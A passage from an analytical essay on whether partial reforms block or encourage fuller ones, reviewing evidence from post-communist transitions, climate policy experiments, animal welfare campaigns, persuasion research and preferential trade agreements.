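Hellman's examples of bankers and managers are evidence that early winners resisted the next reform. His comparison of countries is weaker evidence that these winners made it fail. He warned that the figures on inequality can't establish a cause, and he had no direct measure of the winners' power, so he used political rights and coalition size instead. Countries close to Western Europe may have had both freer elections and faster reforms for other reasons, such as the hope of joining the European Union.

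Even if the winners did stop reform, partial reform may not have blocked full reform in the sense used here. Insiders strong enough to stop reform halfway in 1994 might have been strong enough to prevent a full program in 1991. In that case, full reform was never available, and refusing the partial version would have left the country with central planning. Evidence of blocking would have to come from countries where full reform had a real chance until partial reform enriched its opponents.

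In the table, slow reformers lost less output than either intermediate group, and their inequality rose less. If partial reform caused the difference, then the interim gain in the break-even rule (I) was negative in those years, and a government could have rejected partial reform for that reason alone, without considering blocking.

Later research supports Hellman's view that sharing power can help reform. In *The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform*, Gehlbach and Malesky (2010) use a formal model to show that additional veto players can make change more likely by weakening special interests that prefer an inefficient version of reform. An oil exporter who wants the government to liberalize trade but not prices has to get every veto player to agree to that combination, which is harder when there are more of them. An earlier paper, *The Role of Veto Players in Economic Reform*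 (2007), found support for a similar argument in data from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. These findings qualify the usual view that each extra veto player protects the status quo.

Looking back after 25 years, the Cato Institute, a think tank that campaigns for free markets, reported that fast reformers ended up with better institutions than gradual ones. This fits Hellman's theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that countries with better prospects reformed faster.

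Russia is a harder case for the theory. According to an essay in E-International Relations, Hellman's account fits the rapid transfer of income to a small elite there. But the state later gained power over the businesspeople who had won in the 1990s. In 2003 it arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the main owner of the oil company Yukos, and most of the company ended up in state hands. If the early winners' veto had been the only obstacle to reform, their defeat should have allowed reform to continue. Instead, officials and state companies took over many of the same advantages, which suggests that removing one set of winners is not enough to restart reform if someone else can collect the rents.

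### Winners who want more reform

Other reforms create winners who gain from the next step. A wind turbine maker sells more when a government tightens its climate policy, so it has a reason to campaign for stricter rules. In 1990 Germany passed a law that required utilities to buy renewable power at a guaranteed price. When the government proposed cutting that price in 1997, wind and solar companies protested alongside farmers and metalworkers, and parliament kept the price. In 2000 Germany replaced the law with a stronger one.

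The oil exporter and the turbine maker both owe their profits to an unfinished reform, but finishing it would affect those profits differently. People can often estimate these effects before they pass the first step. Gas companies, for example, gain when a climate law makes coal more expensive but lose if a later law makes gas more expensive too, so they may help pass the first law and then become powerful opponents of the second.

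The answer can also depend on the long-run alternative. Suppose a permit market like the one in the 2009 bill gives a company 100 free permits a year and it needs only 80. It sells the other 20 at $20 each and makes $400. If Congress tightens the cap so that the company gets 95 permits and the price rises to $40, it sells 15 and makes $600. But if Congress replaces the permits with a carbon tax of $20, the company pays $1,600. It therefore has a reason to support a tighter cap and fight the tax. A company that needs 120 permits would oppose both, since the tighter cap would raise its yearly bill for extra permits from $400 to $1,000.

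The Carbon Tax Center therefore had good reason to worry that permit holders would resist a tax. Groups that wanted a tougher cap had to work out whether companies selling permits would have more influence than companies buying them.

Winners who want more reform won't necessarily want the best reform. A solar company may prefer a subsidy for solar power to a carbon tax that would also help its competitors. Winners may also be too weak to get what they want. The Inflation Reduction Act gave many American companies and towns a stake in clean energy, and much of the investment went to districts represented by Republicans. Congress still cut the subsidies before some of the factories they were meant to support had opened.

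## Testing by experiment whether small steps reduce support for larger ones

TheClean.org predicted that voters would treat a weak climate law as a win and stop asking for a strong one. Behavioral scientists can test part of this prediction. They offer or describe a weak policy to a randomly chosen group of participants, then ask all participants whether they support a strong one. If support is lower in that group than among the rest, the weak policy has caused *crowding out*. Crowding out blocks the strong policy only if the lost support changes what legislators do, which these experiments don't measure.

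### A carbon tax and a green-energy default

A *nudge* steers people towards an option without forbidding the others or making them much more expensive. For example, a government can require electricity companies to put customers on a renewable plan by default and let anyone who objects leave it. Some critics worried that governments would use nudges in place of taxes and regulation. In 2017 Richard Thaler, an economist who helped make nudges popular, pointed out that the only source cited for such a view was a newspaper op-ed, which George Loewenstein had co-written. In the blog post *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, Loewenstein and his colleagues David Hagmann and Emily Ho recall that Thaler's remark prompted them to design a test.

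"Nudging out support for a carbon tax" (2019) reports six experiments. In the first, 201 people from an online labor market read about a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a green-energy default, then imagined that they were policymakers. Half could introduce the tax or do nothing. The others could introduce the tax, the default, both or neither. When the tax was the only option, 70 percent chose it. When the default was also available, 55 percent chose the tax, either alone or with the default. The estimate of this fall is rough because the sample was small, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2 to 29 percentage points.

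| Test | People | Support for the tax alone, or before the nudge | Support for the tax alongside the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat, with the tax's costs stressed | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Green default, costs stressed | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Retirement default, costs stressed | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| One policy at a time | 409 | 61% | 43% |
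| One policy at a time, policy-school alumni | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| One policy at a time, final experiment | 379 | 70% | 60% |

The fall in the first repeat was not statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7 percent of the time (p = 0.069). The fall among people who read that the tax would raise the price of heating, transportation and other goods was not significant either (p = 0.114). But both falls were about 8 points, and chance alone would rarely produce two that large (combined p of about 0.02).

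The next experiment tested whether people simply dislike adopting two policies at once. It offered some participants a retirement nudge, in which employers enroll workers in a pension plan by default. The retirement nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax, while the green default cut support by 19 points. People seem to stop supporting the tax only when the nudge addresses the same problem. The size of the effect is less certain, because almost the same question produced a fall of only 8 points in the previous experiment.

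In the fourth experiment, most participants decided on one policy before they read about the other. This is closer to an interim measure, since 84 percent of those who started with the default had adopted it by the time they reached the tax. Support for the tax was 18 points lower in that order. Support for expanding Social Security likewise fell from 59 to 41 percent when a retirement savings default came first. Putting the stronger policy first did not reduce support for either default.

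The effect largely persisted among people with policy expertise. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein repeated the test with 641 alumni of Carnegie Mellon's public policy school, more than half of whom had worked on public policy. When the nudge came first, support for the carbon tax fell by 17 points and support for expanding Social Security fell by 10, though the second fall was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068).

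People in the first experiment rated the carbon tax and the default as about equally effective and the tax as more painful. Anyone who believes that has a good reason to choose the default alone, but the belief is wrong, because a carbon tax would reduce emissions much more. Even participants who knew this became less likely to choose the tax once the default was available. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein think that a nudge gives people false hope of solving the problem without much cost.

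In the final experiment, support for the tax was 70 percent when it came first and 60 percent when it followed the default (p = 0.064). Support for the tax rose to 72 percent when participants also read that the default would have a small effect and that most emissions come from other sources, and to 73 percent when they read that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes. Support for the default stayed at around 80 percent.

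Telling people how little a weak measure does may therefore prevent crowding out without making the weak measure less popular. But no group received the same information with the tax first, so some of the recovery may have come from the information making the tax more attractive in general, particularly where participants read about lower taxes.

### Experiments on exposure to individual solutions

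*Costly Distractions* (Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether merely learning about small solutions distracts people from large ones. In two experiments with 1,800 people, some participants read about policies aimed at individual behavior, such as awareness campaigns, and others read about taxes and mandates. The policies addressed climate change, retirement savings and public health. People who read about policies aimed at individual behavior were more likely to propose similar policies and to hold individuals responsible for the problem. They were also more likely to donate to an organization that educates individuals than to one that seeks systemic reform.

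*Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to Iran and Australia. In the first experiment, 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students each rated the effectiveness of ten climate policies. Depending on the group, eight, five or two of these were individual solutions, and the rest were systemic ones such as regulations. Participants then rated their support for government policies, including a carbon tax, and said how much society needed to change.

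The second experiment tested a stronger contrast with about 625 members of the Australian public. One group rated eight individual solutions, another rated eight systemic solutions and the third took a science quiz. All the solutions concerned energy, because earlier work suggested that crowding out is most likely when two measures address the same problem.

Exposure to individual solutions had no significant effect on the main outcomes in any of the three samples. Ghasemi and colleagues did find that Australians in the second experiment who reported seeing more individual solutions in daily life were slightly less supportive of climate policy (β = −0.13). But these people were also less inclined to think that individual solutions could replace systemic ones, and neither correlation establishes causation.

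### Why the results differ

Sample size explains only part of the difference. Researchers often express effects in standard deviations (*d*) to compare studies that use different scales. The average effect in the 2019 climate experiments was 0.30, which is usually considered small to moderate. If Ghasemi and colleagues divided their second sample equally, they had about an 86 percent chance of detecting an effect that large between two groups, but only about a one in three chance of detecting one half as large. In each of their two smaller samples, they had a little over a 50 percent chance of detecting the larger effect. Their results are therefore good evidence against an effect of similar size from exposure in Australia, but they don't rule out a weaker one.

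The difference in task matters more. In the 2019 experiments, people had to decide whether a costly tax was still worth having when a cheap default was available. Ghasemi and colleagues asked people to rate policies one by one, so someone could rate both a carbon tax and a recycling campaign highly without giving anything up. Legislators have to choose because their time and political capital are limited, so the 2019 task is more realistic in this respect. A voter who occasionally sees advice about saving energy is closer to the participants in the 2025 study.

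But crowding out can occur without a choice between policies. Ghasemi and colleagues mention an experiment in Japan in which people who filled in a checklist of their own energy-saving habits became less supportive of higher carbon taxes. For *Does private regulation preempt public regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programs. Fairly modest programs reduced demand for stricter regulation in all three groups, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. People seem to have judged whether the problem was already under control, and a program that most companies had not joined did not convince them.

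The results also depend on what the experiments measured. The 2023 experiments measured what people proposed, whom they held responsible and where they gave money, while the 2025 ones measured support for policies. A person can blame consumers more and still want a carbon tax. Ghasemi and colleagues found signs of this among their Iranian and student participants. Those with more faith in individual action supported climate policies more but put less of the responsibility on government. Ghasemi and colleagues also suggest that participants in the 2023 experiments may have copied the kind of policy they had just read about, because the experimenters asked them to think of their own policies before answering other questions.

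Ghasemi and colleagues also wonder whether Australians and Iranians are less likely than Americans or Japanese to see the two kinds of solution as rivals. Nationality seems a weaker explanation, because American studies also disagree with one another. *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior?*, from the Institute for Public Relations, summarizes three US surveys with almost 6,000 participants in total. Reminding people of their own climate-friendly habits made them feel they had done enough, but also made them see themselves as more environmentally minded. Their willingness to act collectively did not fall, and their support for a carbon tax on companies rose.

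The best explanation for these results is that a small step reduces support for a larger one when people see both as solutions to the same problem and think the small step solves most of it. This is still an interpretation, because the experiments differ in many other ways. A proper test would vary both conditions within one experiment.

### Reviews and a four-year panel

Most research on this question is about *spillover*, the effect of one environmentally friendly act on another. Maki, Carrico and colleagues combined the results of earlier studies in *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (2019). Encouraging one act slightly increased people's intentions to do others (d = 0.17) but had almost no effect on what they did (−0.03) or on their support for policies (−0.01). Geiger, Brick and colleagues updated the work on intentions and behavior in *More green than gray?* (2021),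 using 38 studies of 26,613 people. They estimated effects of 0.15 on intentions and 0.01 on behavior.

An average effect near zero can hide opposite effects that cancel out. In *Moderating spillover* (2021), Sparkman, Attari and Weber report that thinking about one's own green behavior rarely reduces support for climate policy, but can do so when people feel they are already taking action. When people consider how their behavior reflects their values, support for policies such as a carbon tax rises. A campaign that praises people for having done their part could therefore reduce support, while one that tells them they are the kind of person who cares about the environment could increase it.

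Some newer experiments still find that a focus on small steps reduces support for larger ones. *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) describes a survey about farming in which people who first thought about low-cost ways of cutting emissions supported national climate policy less. In Stanford's *Why common climate messaging often backfires* (2025), the psychologist Madalina Vlasceanu describes an experiment in which content only about personal behavior made people less likely to commit to voting or joining demonstrations.

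These experiments measured responses soon after people had seen the material, but a 2026 study followed almost 2,800 Australians for two to four years. According to Anthropocene's *Do small climate habits help or hurt the bigger cause?* (2026), people who recycled, cycled to work or ate a greener diet were also more likely to sign petitions, attend demonstrations and support climate policy. People who care about the climate are more likely to do both, so this doesn't show that the small acts led to the large ones.

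Ghasemi (2026) used a statistical model that separates lasting differences between people from changes in the same person over time. When someone took more personal action than usual one year, that did not reliably predict more or less collective action, or any change in policy support, the next year. The panel therefore gives little support to either crowding out or a stepping-stone effect from personal habits. The study does not show how people respond when a government passes a weak law. Such a law may leave people much more convinced that someone has dealt with the problem than using a reusable cup does.

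### The i-frame and the s-frame

The experiments are part of a wider dispute about how behavioral scientists should spend their time. Chater and Loewenstein (2023), in *The i-frame and the s-frame*, distinguish policies that help individuals make better choices within the existing system (the *i-frame*), such as a calorie-counting app, from policies that change the system's rules (the *s-frame*), such as a tax on sugary drinks. They argue that their field has concentrated on individuals and so drawn attention away from the laws and institutions that cause most of the problems.

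They also think companies encourage this. *The Long Push To Blame Systemic Problems On Individuals*, an excerpt from their later book, begins with an American advertisement in which an actor in Native American costume paddles a canoe through floating trash. The group behind it, Keep America Beautiful, had support from drinks and packaging companies, which had an interest in blaming litter on the people who dropped it. Companies' use of this tactic shows that they expect it to work, but doesn't show whether it does.

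Sunstein (2023) replied that no empirical evidence supports the claim that helping individuals makes systemic reform less likely. He also argued that governments often use behavioral science to reform institutions. None of the experiments observed a reform, so his first point is correct if he meant reforms that failed because of a nudge. But the 2019 experiments had already found a fall in public support, so the point is too strong if he meant support.

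Others argue that small measures can prepare people for larger ones. Zhao and Chen (2023), in *i-Frame interventions enhance s-frame interventions*, cite the United Kingdom's small charge for plastic bags, after which support grew for other measures such as charges on plastic bottles. The bag charge changed prices, so it was arguably a small systemic reform. If so, it is better evidence about interim measures than a study of nudges would be, although opinions may also have changed for other reasons.

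In *Where next for behavioral public policy?* (Chater, 2023), their response to critics, Chater and Loewenstein say that behavioral scientists should study how to build support for systemic reforms that policy experts already favor. Many of their critics want the same thing, so the remaining disagreement is about whether work on individual behavior takes attention that reform needs.

The case for a small measure also depends on how much good it does. Raimi (2022) notes that even the best behavioral programs achieve only a fraction of what a carbon tax or limits on power plants could. Hardaker, Asanov and Bartoš (2025), in *No evidence for effectiveness of behavioral interventions to mitigate climate change*, reanalyzed 144 estimates from 91 studies, allowing for the tendency of researchers and journals to publish successes. They found no evidence that the programs work on average, though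 particular ones might. Under the break-even rule, a measure that does almost no good is worth adopting only if it causes almost no blocking. Blocking is therefore a stronger objection to an ineffective energy-saving campaign than to a weak cap on emissions, which would do some good while it lasted.

### Animal welfare reform and abolition

Campaigners for farm animals have a similar dispute. More than a hundred companies, including Unilever and Nestlé, have promised to buy only cage-free eggs. Some advocates see such promises as steps towards ending animal farming. Gary Francione, a legal scholar who wants people to stop using animals altogether, thinks the promises make an end to farming animals less likely. He argues that reforms persuade the public that farmers now treat animals well, so people become more comfortable eating them. He also thinks welfare campaigns reinforce the idea that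 animals are property, whose economic value comes before their interests.

Some legal scholars have made a similar argument about the death penalty. They suggest that regulating it made jurors less anxious about imposing it, because jurors felt less responsible for the result.

Some of the evidence for momentum comes from what people buy. When California voted on banning battery cages in 2008, news coverage of the measure appears to have increased demand for cage-free and organic eggs and reduced demand for other eggs. Over a longer period, Americans ate less meat when the media covered farm animal welfare more. But shoppers who switch to cage-free eggs are still buying eggs, and may be the satisfied customers Francione has in mind. The fall in meat consumption is better evidence against his view, though the coverage may have described cruelty as well as reforms.

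In *The Effects of Exposure to Information about Animal Welfare Reforms*, Harris, Ladak and Mathur (2022) tested the two views in an experiment. They randomly assigned 1,520 US adults to read an article about companies' cage-free promises, the use of battery cages or traffic jams. Participants then answered five questions on a seven-point scale, including whether they would support bans on factory farming, slaughterhouses and all animal farming.

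| Comparison | Difference in opposition to animal farming | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reform article vs. traffic article | +0.14 points | −0.07 to 0.35 |
| Battery-cage article vs. traffic article | +0.23 points | 0.03 to 0.44 |
| Reform article vs. battery-cage article | −0.10 points | −0.30 to 0.11 |

The reform article had no significant effect on opposition to animal farming, and the first interval excludes a fall of more than 0.07 points on the seven-point scale. If reading about reforms makes people complacent, the effect in this experiment was tiny or was offset by something else.

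Harris and colleagues looked for such offsetting effects. Compared with the traffic article, the reform article made people more optimistic that factory farming would end and more inclined to think that other Americans opposed it. Both beliefs were associated with greater opposition to animal farming. The reform article's estimated effects on opposition through these beliefs were very small (d = 0.08 and d = 0.03). These estimates are also less reliable than the main comparison, because the researchers assigned the articles at random but not the beliefs. People who already opposed animal farming may have become optimistic more readily.

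They found no sign of the two effects that Francione predicted. People who read about reforms were less likely than those who read about traffic to believe that farmers treat animals well, probably because readers of an article about removing cages also learn that the cages exist. The comparison with the battery-cage article was slightly less favorable to reform, since it did not rule out a very small increase in the belief that animals are there for people to use (p = 0.076).

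The reform article increased support for further welfare reforms, such as better conditions for pigs (d = 0.15 compared with the traffic article). This is somewhat encouraging for advocates whose long-run alternative is a series of stricter welfare laws, but less so for those who want abolition, because the effect on opposition to farming was uncertain. Neither group has reason from this result to prefer talking about reforms, since the article about battery cages increased support for further reforms at least as much.

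This experiment tests the effect of reading one short article. Francione is partly concerned with what happens after shoppers have seen welfare labels for years and advocacy groups have spent their budgets on campaigns against cages. A 2017 survey found that 75 percent of US adults thought the animal products they bought usually came from humanely treated animals, but nobody knows how much reforms contributed to that belief. The reforms also give many hens more room to move whether or not abolition ever comes, so an advocate who rejects them has to take that loss into account.

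### The foot in the door

Older research gives a reason to expect small steps to increase support for larger ones. *Compliance without Pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966) tested whether people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. Researchers asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving on their front lawns. When this was the first request, 17 percent agreed. Among people who had agreed two weeks earlier to display a three-inch sign about safe driving, 76 percent did. Even an earlier request to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful raised the figure to nearly half. Psychologists call this the *foot-in-the-door effect*.

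Later studies usually found a much smaller effect. In 1983, Arthur Beaman and colleagues reviewed 15 years of research and found that nearly half the studies showed no effect or the opposite effect. Researchers who repeated the original work in Poland and Ukraine found the effect in one of the two countries in 2003 and in neither in 2013.

*The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) argues that results are mixed because a first request sets off several processes at once. People may conclude from their own behavior that they are helpful, or want to be consistent, but they may also resent the pressure. *When Manipulation Backfires* (Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger, 1999) found that when the same person made the larger request immediately after the small one, people were less likely to agree than if they had never heard the small one. This drop in agreement disappeared when the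 larger request came two days later or from a different person.

The opposite idea is *moral licensing*, in which a good deed makes people feel entitled to behave worse afterwards. Ferguson (2024), in *Influences of past moral behavior*, combined 217 results from 31,242 people. Licensing appeared reliably only in studies that gave people a chance to do something bad, and consistent good behavior only in foot-in-the-door studies that asked people to help others, where the effect was moderate (g = 0.44, on a scale similar to d).

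The foot-in-the-door effect depends on people having agreed to a first step, so it matters whether they helped bring about an interim measure or merely live under it. A volunteer who collected signatures for a weak climate law has taken that step and may agree to take another, but a voter who heard about the law on the news has not. The effect therefore supports the National Wildlife Federation's hope of keeping a coalition together more than any hope of winning over the general public. Even with volunteers, asking for more as soon as the law passes may be a mistake.

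### From stated support to laws

Most of these experiments end within minutes, while the dispute over the 2009 bill was about years of politics. An early effect could fade as people forget about the weak policy, or grow if politicians keep telling voters that a landmark law has solved the problem. Asking people about a hypothetical tax also produces high support. Around 70 percent of participants chose the carbon tax in several of the 2019 experiments, but voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018, after campaigns in which opponents stressed the cost.

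A fall in support doesn't necessarily make a law less likely to pass. If support drops from 70 to 55 percent, the law keeps its majority. If it drops from 61 to 43 percent, the law could lose a referendum, but a legislature may pay more attention to a few committed voters and donors than to either figure. None of these experiments includes the oil exporters or permit holders who might fight the next reform. So however much or little crowding out they find, the experiments don't show whether blocking will occur.

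The comparison is often wrong too. Most of the 2019 experiments compared a menu of policies that included the weak one with a menu that didn't. But a campaigner deciding whether to support a weak bill needs to know what people will want after it passes and what they will want after it fails. Defeat may make people angry and more willing to act, or it may convince them that nothing can pass.

A better experiment would use a real weak measure. Suppose a state plans to introduce a green-energy default but can't start in every town in the same year. It could choose the first towns by lottery. Researchers would interview the same residents before the lottery, a month after the first towns start, and then each year until the remaining towns join. They could also run a separate survey in other states, telling randomly chosen voters about real weak bills that had recently passed or failed, to compare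 the effects of passage and failure.

Interviewing people beforehand makes the estimates more precise, because each person's earlier answer accounts for much of the variation in later ones. Researchers have worried that asking twice changes the answers. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* describes a test with 13,163 US adults that supports asking twice in most survey experiments.

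Along with stated support, the interviewers should record actions that take money or effort, such as donating part of their payment to a campaign for a carbon tax or writing to a representative. They should include activists and officials, as Malhotra and colleagues did, since a bill can fail because a few hundred organizers stopped campaigning. Some towns could receive a letter describing the default as a solution, and others a letter describing it as a first step and explaining how little it will achieve. If crowding out occurs only after the first letter, the wording is the cause and the state can change it.

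The experiment would need a large sample. If each person is interviewed once, it takes about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in support from 50 to 45 percent, and almost 10,000 to have the same chance of detecting a fall of two points. Assigning whole towns by lottery would require even more people, spread over many towns, because neighbors tend to resemble one another. The researchers should decide in advance how large a fall would matter, and report the largest fall that their results can't rule out. Otherwise, readers couldn't tell whether "no significant effect" meant that crowding out was negligible or that the researchers interviewed too few people to detect it.

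## Testing with historical records whether partial reforms stopped full ones

Historical records can cover decades after a reform, far longer than a survey experiment, and they include the lobbyists and party leaders whom experiments leave out. But nobody assigns weak laws at random. The places that pass them usually differ from those that don't, and these differences may also affect whether a strong law follows.

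### Why the order of events proves little

Suppose 40 states debate a weak climate law and 20 pass it. Twenty years later, 9 of those 20 have a strong law, compared with 7 of the other 20, so the weak law seems to have helped states pass a strong one. The table splits these invented results by whether voters favored climate policy at the start.

| Voters at the start | Strong law later, where the weak law passed | Strong law later, where it did not |
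|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 9 of 15 (60%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Hostile | 0 of 5 (0%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| All states | 9 of 20 (45%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |

In both kinds of state, a strong law was 20 percentage points less likely where the weak law had passed. The totals don't show this because public opinion is a *common cause* of both laws. Most of the weak laws passed in states with favorable voters, who also helped strong laws pass.

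*Reverse causation* is harder to correct for. In Buisseret and Bernhardt's model, an opponent of reform may concede a weak law because a strong one is coming. If real politicians do this, weak laws will be most common where strong laws were already likely, and will look like stepping stones even if each one delayed a strong law. If campaigners accept weak laws only where they have given up on strong ones, weak laws will instead look like obstacles even if they blocked nothing.

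Selective memory affects which cases people study. A history of a successful reform usually describes the smaller reforms that came before it. Few people write about weak laws that led nowhere, or about strong laws that passed without an interim step. Someone who collects examples from such histories will therefore find mostly partial reforms that led to full ones, while disappointed campaigners will mostly supply examples of partial reforms that blocked them.

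### What a good test needs

- *A comparison group.* Researchers need places that could have adopted the interim measure but didn't, to stand in for the counterfactual.
- *Trends before the measure.* If support for the strong law was already rising faster in the places that passed the weak one, a later difference may only continue the earlier one.
- *A dose-response check.* If weak laws block strong ones, a weak law that covers most of the economy should usually block more than one that covers a single industry.
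- *A placebo outcome.* This is something that the common cause would affect but the interim measure would not. If states with weak climate laws also raised their minimum wage sooner, they probably had more liberal voters, and that could explain a difference in later climate laws too.
- *A check on the mechanism.* If a weak law makes people complacent, campaign groups should lose members and donations soon after it passes.
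- *A stated time horizon.* A weak law that delays a strong one by ten years may look harmless after thirty. Researchers should choose the period before they see the results.

### Trade deals between a few countries

Economists studying trade have come closest to meeting these requirements. Members of the World Trade Organization normally charge one another the same tariff on a given product, called the general tariff here. A *preferential trade agreement* lets a few countries charge one another less. The long-run alternative is lower tariffs for everyone. In 1991 the economist Jagdish Bhagwati asked whether preferential agreements are "building blocks" that help bring this about or "stumbling blocks" that prevent it. General tariffs still matter a great deal, since more than four fifths of world trade in goods takes place without preferences (Gonciarz and Verbeet, 2025, *Over 80 per cent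 of global merchandise trade is on most-favoured-nation basis*).

Economic theory doesn't settle whether partial reforms stop full ones. Suppose the European Union (EU) charges a 10 percent tariff on shirts from most countries and nothing on shirts from Morocco. If it cuts the general tariff to 4 percent, Morocco's advantage shrinks from 10 percentage points to 4. Morocco will object, and the EU may listen if it gave Morocco the advantage in return for help with something else, such as controlling migration. Economists call this loss of advantage *preference erosion*, and avoiding it is a reason to keep general tariffs high.

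When a tariff preference causes *trade diversion*, by contrast, it gives the country a reason to lower its tariff for everyone. Suppose a country charges a 15 percent tariff on shirts that an outside supplier sells for $100. Shoppers pay $115 and the government collects $15. A new trade partner sells shirts for $110 and pays no tariff, so shoppers switch and save $5, while the government loses $15. If the government then cuts its general tariff to 5 percent, shoppers return to the outside supplier and pay $105, and the government collects $5.

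### Evidence of blocking in the United States and Europe

*Preferential Trade Agreements as Stumbling Blocks for Multilateral Trade Liberalization* (Limão 2006) compares products instead of countries. The United States negotiated its general tariffs in the Tokyo Round of world trade talks, which ended in 1979, and in the Uruguay Round, which ended in 1994. Between those rounds, some products began to enter the country at preferential tariffs and others didn't. A change of president or a recession would have affected both groups, so it can't easily explain a difference between them. Limão estimated that the United States would have cut its general tariffs by twice as much without its preferential agreements.

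Karacaovali and Limão (2008), in *The Clash of Liberalizations*, applied a similar method to the EU. In the Uruguay Round, the EU cut its general tariffs by an average of 4.4 percentage points on products without duty-free preferences, but by only 2.9 points on products that at least one partner could export to it duty-free. The gap of 1.5 points remained after they allowed for the concessions other countries offered and the political weight of European producers.

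Reverse causation was a serious possibility, because a partner might ask for preferences on the products whose general tariffs it expected to stay high. Karacaovali and Limão therefore used an *instrumental variable*, which predicts the interim measure but should affect the outcome only through that measure. Their main instrument was whether partners exported the product to the EU in 1994, with or without a preference, since the new general tariffs only began to take effect in 1995.

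The gap was larger, about 2.2 points, for products that every partner exported duty-free. It disappeared for products on which partners still paid a reduced tariff. Preference erosion would predict this, because the EU could protect the partners' advantage by cutting the reduced tariff too. The gap was also absent for products from countries that joined the EU, such as Spain and Sweden, which the EU could compensate with money. These differences make a common cause less likely, because it would have to produce the gap in the first group of products and not in the other two.

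The comparison group is weak. About 94 percent of the products in the sample had a duty-free preference, and roughly half of the rest were processed foods, which the EU protects heavily. General tariffs started at an average of 12.8 percent on products without preferences and 7.6 percent on products with them. Relative to those starting levels, the cuts were slightly larger for products with preferences, at 38 percent compared with 34 percent. But Karacaovali and Limão still found smaller cuts on products with preferences after adjusting for the starting tariff. The gap narrowed but remained when they excluded processed foods.

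Later work also makes the result less certain. Ketterer (2015), in *EU Regionalism and External Tariff Protection*, found less clear-cut support for blocking in the EU. A case study of US imports, *Preferential trade agreements*, found blocking in *bound* tariffs, the ceilings a country promises not to exceed, but not in the tariffs the United States actually charged.

### The opposite result in Latin America

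In *Does Regionalism Affect Trade Liberalization Towards Non-Members?*, Estevadeordal, Freund and Ornelas (2008) followed 100 industries in ten Latin American countries from 1990 to 2001. They tested whether a cut in an industry's preferential tariff predicted a change in its general tariff the next year, controlling for each country's overall trade policy that year and the long-run trend in each of its industries.

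They found a stepping-stone effect, in which a country that cut its preferential tariff by one percentage point tended to lower its general tariff by almost 0.2 points the following year. Giving preferences to important suppliers had a larger effect. If a country with the sample's average general tariff of 15.2 percent gave duty-free access to partners who supplied 23 percent of its imports, also the sample average, it would tend to lower its general tariff by about 3.1 points within a year.

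The timing supports this interpretation. Cuts in preferential tariffs predicted later cuts in general ones, but general cuts did not predict later preferential ones. The effect was also absent in *customs unions*, whose members agree to charge a common tariff on goods from outside. Estevadeordal and colleagues argue that if the pattern arose because some industries were easier to open to trade, it should have appeared in customs unions too.

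But an industry may become easier to open to trade in several countries at once, for instance because its world price rises. *Preferential Trade Agreements*, a later survey by Limão, describes how Crivelli reanalyzed the same data and controlled for changes that affected an industry across the region in a given year. The average effect was then no longer statistically significant, and an effect remained only for products that had started with above-average tariffs. *Complements or Substitutes*, another study of Latin America, found stepping-stone effects in some industries, no link in others and signs of blocking in a few.

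### Explaining the disagreement

The most popular explanation is that the effect depends on how high a country's general tariffs were at the start. When they are already low, the country has little advantage to offer its preferred partners, and every further cut erodes it. When they are high, trade diversion costs more, so the country gains more from cutting them. The United States and Japan began the Uruguay Round with average general tariffs of about 7 percent and the EU with about 8 percent, and researchers have found that preferences held back general tariff cuts in all three. Canada began with about 12 percent, and its preferences under the North American Free Trade Agreement seem to have led to lower general tariffs. Limão's survey treats this pattern as one of the field's two robust findings, along with the finding that customs unions show no effect in either direction.

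Estevadeordal and colleagues offer two more explanations. First, the US and EU studies examined tariffs that governments had bargained over, while Latin American governments mostly changed theirs on their own. Second, rich countries often give preferences in return for help with matters other than trade, and would have less to bargain with if general tariffs fell, while Latin American countries usually exchanged one preference for another.

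Kuenzel and Sharma (2021), in *Preferential Trade Agreements and MFN Tariffs*, tested some of these ideas with data from a varied group of countries between 2000 and 2011. They measured the share of a country's imports of each product that came from its preferential partners. To avoid reverse causation, they predicted this share from what the partners sold to the rest of the world. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share lowered the general tariff by 0.4 points, and by more where trade diversion put more tariff revenue at risk.

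Kuenzel and Sharma found no difference between high-tariff and low-tariff countries, which counts against the popular explanation. The effect came mainly from countries with *deeper* agreements, which cover more policies besides tariffs. They think deeper agreements divert more trade from outsiders, which gives governments a stronger reason to let the outsiders back in. Like the Latin American study, theirs found no effect in customs unions.

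Their results don't refute the US and EU findings, because an import share can rise without any new preference. Overall, the evidence suggests that preferences slowed some tariff cuts in rich economies during one round of talks, and that stepping-stone effects have been more common elsewhere. Preferences only partly blocked cuts in the EU, which still lowered its general tariffs on products with preferences.

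These studies compare products, so they cannot detect harm that affects all products equally. For example, if negotiators spent so much time on small agreements that a world trade round failed, general tariffs would stay high on every product. Karacaovali and Limão accept that world rounds are too rare to test this statistically. Instead, they calculated that even if the Uruguay Round would have failed without the EU's preferential agreements, those agreements would still have kept general tariffs about 1.2 points higher overall.

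The evidence also comes from decades in which tariffs were mostly falling. *From Tariff Changes to Trade Effects* (2026) points out that economists developed many of their tools to study tariff cuts and now have to study increases. Even if a tariff preference speeds up cuts, it may not slow increases.

### The House of Lords from 1969 to 2026

Most political disputes don't provide a large set of cases to compare, as a study of thousands of products does. Michael Foot's opposition to Lords reform in 1969, for example, concerned one chamber in one country. But Foot predicted that a partial reform would give the Lords more legitimacy and a longer life, and later events provide some evidence about whether he was right.

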